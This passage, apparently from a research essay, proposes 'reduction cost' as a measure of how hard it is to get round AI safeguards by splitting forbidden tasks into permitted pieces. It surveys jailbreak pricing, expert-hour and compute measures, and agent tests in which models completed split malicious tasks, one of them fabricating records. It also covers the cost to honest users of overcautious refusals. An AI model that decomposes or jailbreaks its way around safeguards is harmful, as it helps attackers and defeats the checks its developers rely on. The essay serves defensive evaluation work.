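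Diagnosing a failed experiment is a separate obstacle because it means interpreting ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* tests this ability with 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas. As models get better at diagnosing failures, attackers will notice mistakes sooner, and long chains lose most of their protection when mistakes are noticed early. Repeating a failed step will still take time and materials.

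A large gain in laboratory skill might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the wet-lab trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected other obstacles to remain. The trial omitted several obstacles, including acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and connecting the tasks into one continuous process.

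### Assembly that needs an expert

Some tasks remain hard even after the attacker has all the answers. In the hacking tests by Russinovich and colleagues, a small local model solved none of 14 puzzles with GPT-5.5's help, while a larger one solved eight. The expertise needed to assemble the answers depends largely on how easily the attacker can tell that something is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives non-experts significant uplift only if its information is reliably accurate, because they usually can't check it themselves. The information must also be detailed and cover the vast majority of the steps where they need help. Reduction can make answers less accurate, because splitting a question can remove context the model needs. A novice may then build on an error that would prompt an expert to ask again.

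In the agent tests in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, many attempts nearly worked. GPT-5 mini passed 87% of the individual checks on split tasks but completed only 68% of the tasks. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 62% and 43%. An attacker who could find and fix the remaining faults would exceed these completion rates. Some faults called for human judgment, as when an agent fabricated records that had the right format but would not have fooled anyone who examined them.

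Assembly was easier in Sun and colleagues' programming tasks, where the plan specified what each piece should produce, so a faulty piece was easy to identify.

### Tasks that split easily

Software and office work is often easy to reduce to permitted tasks because it consists of common operations. *Hidden in Plain Sight* builds all 253 DecompBench tasks from a list of 335 such operations, including querying a database, changing a file and sending a message. Millions of people do these things at work every day, so blocking any of them would affect many honest users.

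The tasks cover eight categories of harm. Audit tampering accounts for 24.5% of the tasks and financial crime for 22.1%. The other six categories have roughly 15 to 33 tasks each and are data theft, destruction of systems or data, harassment, unauthorised access, social engineering and attacks on software supply chains. No category consistently had the highest or lowest completion rate across the seven agents.

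With only 15 tasks, a completion rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences. But the result makes sense, because the same operations serve every category. An agent that changes a database record does much the same work whether the purpose is fraud or harassment. The category of harm may therefore not predict reduction cost well when all the work happens in ordinary software.

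Tasks whose difficult part is innocent can be even easier to reduce. In the programming experiment by Jones and colleagues, the attacker needed only one request per attempt, because a weak model could add the harmful part on its own. Some harmful tasks need no reduction. When GPT-5 mini was given 99 unsplit malicious tasks from an earlier benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, it refused only 24% and completed 59%.

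Sun and colleagues give the clearest count of how many refused tasks split successfully. In their screening, 262 of the 491 programming tasks (53%) yielded a working program from a single plan, with one request per piece and no retries. The others failed because a piece didn't work or the pieces didn't work together. Of the 2,149 pieces, 111 came back in an unusable form and 193 failed their tests. The other 86% worked.

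Those failures alone could explain almost the whole loss. If tasks average 4.4 pieces and each piece independently has an 86% chance of working, all the pieces would work in about 51% of tasks. So assembly was probably a minor problem, although some of the loss could come from assembly errors if faulty pieces were concentrated in the same tasks. A second independent try at each failed piece would raise the 51% to about 92%, so 53% is probably a low estimate for an attacker who can test each piece and ask again.

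Sun and colleagues designed every task as a program with two to six separate outputs, and the DecompBench researchers also built their tasks to break into ordinary steps, so their results don't estimate how many forbidden tasks in general an attacker could split. Neither group measured this on a representative sample of the requests that models refuse. That sample would presumably include many tasks with a necessary piece that is harmful in itself. Both groups tried to exclude such tasks.

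### Comparing types of harm

Better models will probably make long chains, laboratory work and expert assembly less of an obstacle, because they make fewer mistakes and can do more of the checking. Better models don't change how many honest people want a particular piece, although a better local model might supply it. A provider's most durable protection may therefore be to identify and consistently refuse rare pieces that an attacker can't get elsewhere.

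The table applies the four properties to several types of harm. "Measured" means an experiment tested the property, usually on a simplified or harmless version of the task. "Inferred" means the entry is a judgment based on the nature of the work, which is much weaker evidence.

| Type of harm | Rare necessary piece | Long chain | Work by hand | Expert assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and tampering inside company software | Unlikely (inferred) | No, three to nine pieces (measured) | No (measured) | Little, with 32–68% of split tasks completed (measured) |
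| Small harmful programs | Unlikely (inferred) | No, two to six pieces (measured) | No (measured) | Little, with 53% working from one plan (measured) |
| Breaking into unfamiliar systems | Unlikely, since defenders need the same help (inferred) | Varies (inferred) | No (measured) | Yes, results depended strongly on the local model (measured) |
| Answering hazardous biology questions | Varies by question (inferred) | No (measured) | No (measured) | Little for multiple-choice questions (measured) |
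| Producing a biological weapon | Likely for some routes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, for novices with mid-2025 models (measured on a harmless stand-in) | Yes, but less with newer models (inferred) |
| Producing a chemical weapon | Likely for some routes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

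## Could reduction cost serve as a robustness score?

Several groups already measure safeguards by the dollars, expert hours, computing or steps needed to defeat them. They almost always take these measurements for jailbreaks.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives prices in dollars. Its published results date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Timm and colleagues randomly combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks and tried them on four companies' leading models. They tested in stages to save money. A candidate had to work on half of 8 harmful requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on three-quarters of all 72 requests in that domain.

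The headline price is the amount the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. This implies they spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A jailbreak counted if it worked in any one of five domains. In this random search, none worked in biology on either model.

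An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who stops at the first success. This second estimate gives less weight to near-identical jailbreaks and includes the cost of about 100 tests to confirm that a candidate is reliable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cybersecurity jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, while the second method gives $206.

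Neither method includes the cost of acquiring skill. When one experienced tester chose the combinations by hand, the share of candidates that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% (385 of 500) on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% (231 of 500) on Gemini. An expert would therefore pay much less in fees than the headline price, but only after years of practice.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their lower bound of about $14,200 comes from a standard statistical rule. If none of $n$ random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/n$ of all such candidates do. With 1,000 candidates that is 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average. Because the bound applies to the average, an attacker who spent a tenth as much would still have almost a one-in-ten chance of success. The leaderboard lists the same $14,200 for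 every model and domain where the search found nothing, so the figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any safeguard.

The lack of biology jailbreaks found for Grok and Gemini is also weak evidence of safety. FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the biology answers that human experts considered successful jailbreaks. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed. The rate must vary between jailbreaks, though, because the expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

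The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues describe these attacks as powerful but often more complex and expensive, and plan to add them in later versions.

### Expert hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures robustness by the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute compared two models released six months apart. For biology, its tester needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack.

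Unlike fees, hours reflect the attacker's skill, because a novice would take far longer. But each figure seems to come from a single effort by one expert, and another expert might have been much faster or slower. The figures also vary widely within one model. The model that took five hours to jailbreak for harmful biology requests took 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.

Later figures are mostly for cybersecurity. The news site The Decoder reported that the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see its decisions in real time, which a real attacker couldn't do.

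FAR.AI found no jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month. A few hours of an expert's time might cost $1,000 or $2,000, far less than $14,200. The two tests weren't equivalent, because before FAR.AI began, OpenAI had worked to block the attacks the institute reported, and FAR.AI's tester couldn't see inside the safeguards. But the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A price measured with one toolkit can therefore be several times what a better-equipped attacker would pay.

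### Computing, steps and ease of use

Computer security has long measured protection by its *work factor*, the computing an attacker needs to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It plots how the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded grows with the computing used, and records how much computing it takes for that share to reach 50%.

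Counting the operations an attack needs reveals differences that success rates hide. An attack that keeps rewriting its prompt eventually succeeded on 99% of requests to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and on 97% of requests to one with 7 billion. To reach 50% success, it needed about 16 trillion operations per request for the small model and 39 trillion for the large one. Part of that gap arises because a larger model takes more computing to produce any reply, harmful or not. Both totals also cost very little money, since a data-centre graphics chip can do that many operations in about a second.

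The ranking of two models can depend on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training raised the computing needed by the prompt-rewriting attack from 31 to 45 trillion operations. Yet an attack that uses the model's internal calculations reached 50% success only on the safer version. Of the three attacks tested, a set of fixed templates needed the least computing, at 21 trillion operations for the original and 25 trillion for the safer version. An attacker who always chose the attack that needed the least computing would have needed only about 16% more for the safer version.

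Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count requests to the guarded model, because each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores 0 and a successful one scores

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of requests after the first and $N$ is the most the attack could make. A success on the first request scores 1, and one that uses the whole budget scores 0.8.

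Chance of detection is part of reduction cost, but this formula captures it poorly. It penalizes a success that uses all of a 20-request budget as much as one that uses all of a 250-request budget, although the second gives the provider many more chances to detect the attack. For one attack, the new score was exactly 20% lower than the old one on all three models tested, falling from 60% to 48% in one case. Apparently the experiment counted each success as using the full budget, so the new score added no information.

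*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) covers a later stage, when someone already has the model's answer. It multiplies the severity of a harm by the chance that this person can carry it out. The paper estimates that chance by having a language model rate the difficulty of carrying out the answer from 1 to 5, based on expertise, equipment, time and legality. Harmful requests in two collections of real conversations averaged 1.35 and 1.13, and those in four common safety tests were rated about 1.5 times as difficult on average. Developers may therefore be testing too little on the easy harms that people actually ask about.

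### Why a perfect score could hide a cheap reduction

The success measures above depend on a judge who looks for harmful help in the model's answers, which a split task may never produce.

Suppose a safeguard blocks every forbidden answer. FAR.AI's method would find no jailbreak at any price, the experts would work for hours without success, and the computing needed to reach 50% would be infinite. But the six-piece task from the earlier worked example would still take 20 requests on average.

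The existing measures also don't include a local model, so they can't separate uplift from what the attacker could already do. They don't count the work of combining the answers, or record a failure when the combined result doesn't work. Expected harm comes closest to recording such failures because it considers whether the user can act on an answer, but it rates one answer at a time.

### Building the score

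A score for reductions can reuse much of this work. It would start with a fixed set of perhaps 100 forbidden tasks, drawn from requests that models actually refuse. Choosing tasks because they split neatly into permitted ones would make every safeguard look weak. The testers would group the tasks by type of harm and report each group separately, since an average could hide an easy route to one serious harm among many hard routes to minor ones. They could use severity ratings like those of Chen and colleagues to help choose the groups.

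The test also specifies one local model, including its version and supporting software. This model first tries each task alone, with as many attempts and as much time as it will later have with help, so that extra attempts don't count as uplift. A task stays in the catalogue only if it meets the earlier conditions for measuring a reduction, and it counts as done only if the final result works.

The testers then try many reductions on each task and let the budget rise. Their main result is the curve

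$$F(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T} \max_{\rho}\, \Pr[\rho \text{ completes } T \text{ within budget } b],$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $\rho$ runs over the reductions tried. In words, $F(b)$ is the average chance of success for an attacker who has budget $b$ and uses the best known reduction for each task. A single task's own curve also gives its reduction cost.

When testers try many reductions and report the success rate of the best one, luck can inflate that rate. If 20 reductions each work half the time and the testers run each one ten times, the best will typically appear to work about 80% of the time. The testers can avoid this by choosing the best reduction from one set of runs and measuring its success rate on a fresh set.

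Parts of this design already exist. OpenAI reports how often GPT-6 Astra withstands jailbreaks as the attacker's budget grows, and a model passes at a budget of ten attempts only if it resists all ten. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measure protection by the number of requests an attacker needs for a stated chance of success. If each independent request succeeds with probability $r$, that number is the smallest $n$ for which

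$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the stated chance. With a 10% chance per request, an attacker needs 29 requests to be 95% sure of at least one success. Their experiments used a harmless stand-in for the forbidden images, as a catalogue of dangerous tasks would also have to do.

The testers report the benign denial rate alongside the curve. For every piece that a successful reduction used, they collect honest requests for the same help and count how many the safeguard blocks. They do the same for ordinary traffic, because a safeguard could allow most of the matched requests and still block many ordinary ones.

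Running such a test on software tasks seems affordable. Ten runs of 40 requests on each of 100 tasks come to 40,000 requests, or $2,000 at five cents each. Trying 20 reductions per task would raise this to $40,000, not counting the cost of designing them. With 100 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between safeguards could easily be due to chance.

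In biology, testers usually have to grade written plans, so a curve's budgets would not reliably estimate what a real attacker would spend. The curve could still rank safeguards tested in the same way.

### Two safeguards that swap places

An invented example shows why the score should be a curve. Suppose the catalogue has 100 tasks, each with four pieces. The local model can't complete any of them alone but always combines the pieces correctly.

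Safeguard A allows any piece 30% of the time, independently on each try. Safeguard B always refuses one necessary piece in each of 60 tasks and allows everything else. The attacker can't get the refused pieces elsewhere. The attacker asks for each piece until the safeguard allows it, then moves on to the next. The table gives the average chance of completing a task.

| Requests allowed per task | Success against A | Success against B |
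|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 40% |
| 8 | 19% | 40% |
| 12 | 51% | 40% |
| 20 | 89% | 40% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 40% |

A test limited to four requests would make A look about 50 times as strong as B. The curves cross at 11 requests, and with 40 requests A offers almost no protection while B still stops 60% of the tasks.

Any single number taken from these curves can mislead. An attacker needs nine requests to reach a 25% success rate against A and four against B, so A looks better. Reaching 50% takes 12 requests against A and is impossible against B, so B looks better, even though it lets 40 of the tasks through at once. The provider should focus on the part of the curve that matches the attackers it expects. A person acting on impulse may give up after a few refusals, while a criminal group with software could send hundreds of requests.

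A refuses 70% of honest requests for these pieces on the first try. B refuses 15% if people ask for all 400 pieces equally often, and would refuse fewer if honest users rarely needed the 60 blocked pieces. Much of A's apparent strength at small budgets comes from refusing requests regardless of who makes them.

### The score depends on the best attack anyone has tried

The most serious objection is that the score gives only an upper bound on reduction cost, and the provider would have no warning when someone found a better reduction.

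The record with jailbreaks suggests that this would happen often. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed around 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported success rates near zero. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and outside experts still found new ones. The searches were still useful, because the best attack they found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI's changes cut that to zero.

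Other branches of security have the same limit. Cryptographers can't prove that most ciphers in daily use are secure, so they estimate a cipher's strength from the best known attack and lower the estimate when someone finds a better one. For image models, Creţu and colleagues similarly ask whether a given attacker can succeed in a reasonable time, because nobody can test every possible attacker.

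A reduction score should therefore be reported with its date and the amount of effort spent looking for reductions. Two safeguards' scores are comparable only if equally skilled testers spent similar effort on each. If the safeguard, local model and catalogue stay the same, later tests can lower the best known cost but not raise it, apart from sampling error. A score that hasn't changed after a year of paid bounties deserves much more trust than one from a week of testing.

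### The score falls when open models improve

Since better downloadable models lower reduction costs, a provider might reasonably complain that its score had fallen because of another company's release.

The testers could publish two curves, much as economists report growth with and without adjusting for inflation. One would use a fixed local model and show whether the provider's safeguards had changed. The other would use the best local model currently available and show how much protection the safeguards offer now. When the curves move apart, the difference comes from the local models.

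The second curve is easy to misread, because tasks leave the catalogue once the local model can do them alone. Suppose half the tasks take 10 requests each and the other half take 100, for an average of 55. A new local model can do the first half alone and needs only 60 requests for each of the others. Every task has become easier for the attacker, but the catalogue's average has risen from 55 to 60. Publishing the number of tasks that left the catalogue would prevent this misunderstanding.

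A falling score can also be useful. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards on the most capable models can delay low-effort misuse even if they can't prevent it permanently. During the delay, defenders can fix vulnerabilities and governments can prepare. Scores collected over several years would help estimate how long that delay lasts for each type of harm.

### Attackers can go elsewhere

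Other providers may offer the attacker an easier route. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this argument about jailbreaks. An attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable models that people can access.

The attacker can also jailbreak the same model, and which route is cheaper depends on how many tasks they have. Assume a reduction costs $50 per task in fees, accounts and time, and a jailbreak costs nothing to reuse once found. At FAR.AI's second estimate of $206 for a cybersecurity jailbreak on Grok 4.5, the jailbreak is cheaper for an attacker with five or more tasks. At $14,200, it is cheaper only for an attacker with more than 284 tasks, and the provider may well fix it before they finish.

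So reduction cost matters most where jailbreaks are expensive, especially for attackers who want only one or two tasks done. A provider whose model can be jailbroken for $58 should address the jailbreak before reduction cost.

A reduction score can still be correct, but it measures only one route through one provider's safeguards. It is most informative when only one provider's model can do the task, because the attacker then can't switch to another provider.

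### Dollars, hours and skill don't add up

Adding money, time, accounts and skill into one cost requires exchange rates, and different attackers have different ones.

In the example above, an attacker facing Safeguard A needs about 13 requests to collect all four pieces, and about nine of them are refused. At five cents a request, that costs less than a dollar. If each refusal carries a 10% risk of losing the account, and a new account takes two hours to set up, the attack takes almost two extra hours on average. That adds more than $90 to the cost for someone who values time at $50 an hour, but someone with plenty of free time might hardly notice. An attacker who succeeds against Safeguard B meets no refusals and loses no accounts. Counting hours as well as fees therefore makes A look considerably better than it does in the table.

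The testers could publish the separate amounts and leave the conversion to readers. This is honest but hard to use, because one safeguard may require more money to get around and the other more time. A better option is to define a few types of attacker in advance, such as a novice with a free weekend, a small criminal group and a well-funded team, and to publish a curve for each. If one safeguard has a higher reduction cost for all of them, the exchange rates don't affect the ranking. If the ranking changes, readers at least know which attackers each safeguard deters.

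These profiles can also account for skill. FAR.AI's results already give two, one for a random search and one for an experienced tester, and Grok 4.5 was weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro under both. Varying the assumptions behind the second dollar estimate also changed the prices a lot but left the order of the models unchanged. Rankings may therefore be much more reliable than prices.

### Refusing more honest requests raises the score

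The simplest way to raise the reduction cost is to refuse more requests, which hurts honest users. Developers already make this tradeoff. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that this can get in the way of honest users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. If the score left out the denial rate, OpenAI would get full credit for the extra blocking and have no reason to reduce the inconvenience.

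Reporting the denial rate beside the curve solves part of the problem. For a fair comparison, testers could set each safeguard to block the same share of matched honest requests, perhaps 1%, and then measure its curve. This requires an adjustable threshold and usually the provider's cooperation. Without these, testers have to report the two results side by side. OpenAI does something similar for GPT-6 Astra, plotting how safely it handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones.

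Testers should check whether honest users can finish their work with the answers they receive, because counting refusals misses vague answers. If a model responds to a question about motors with general advice to consult an engineer, the hobbyist's robot becomes harder to build, but so does an electric bicycle. Testers can use the same automatic checks to find out whether a piece works for an attacker and whether it works for an honest user.

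### Publishing the test could help attackers

A good catalogue lists forbidden tasks, working ways to split them, and which providers allow each piece. Publishing it in full would save readers the work of figuring out how to split the tasks themselves.

FAR.AI faced a milder version of this problem and published a redacted report. It gave the affected companies the full version before release and offers it on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Researchers could report a reduction score the same way. They would publish the curves, the denial rates, the types of harm, the local model and the number of reductions tried, and keep the tasks and splits private.

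Keeping them private also makes the score more accurate. A developer who knew exactly which pieces the test used could block those and little else, and its score would improve much more than its real protection. But outsiders then can't check the results themselves. It would help if a second group of testers built its own catalogue and compared rankings.

Attackers can use even a bare ranking to decide where to start. For jailbreaks, this probably helps them little, since FAR.AI says that someone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching. A tested split of a dangerous biological task would help an attacker more, because it contains much of the expertise that the attacker lacks. Testers should probably avoid creating such splits and measure harmless stand-ins instead, even though the results will be a less accurate guide to the reduction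 cost of the real task.
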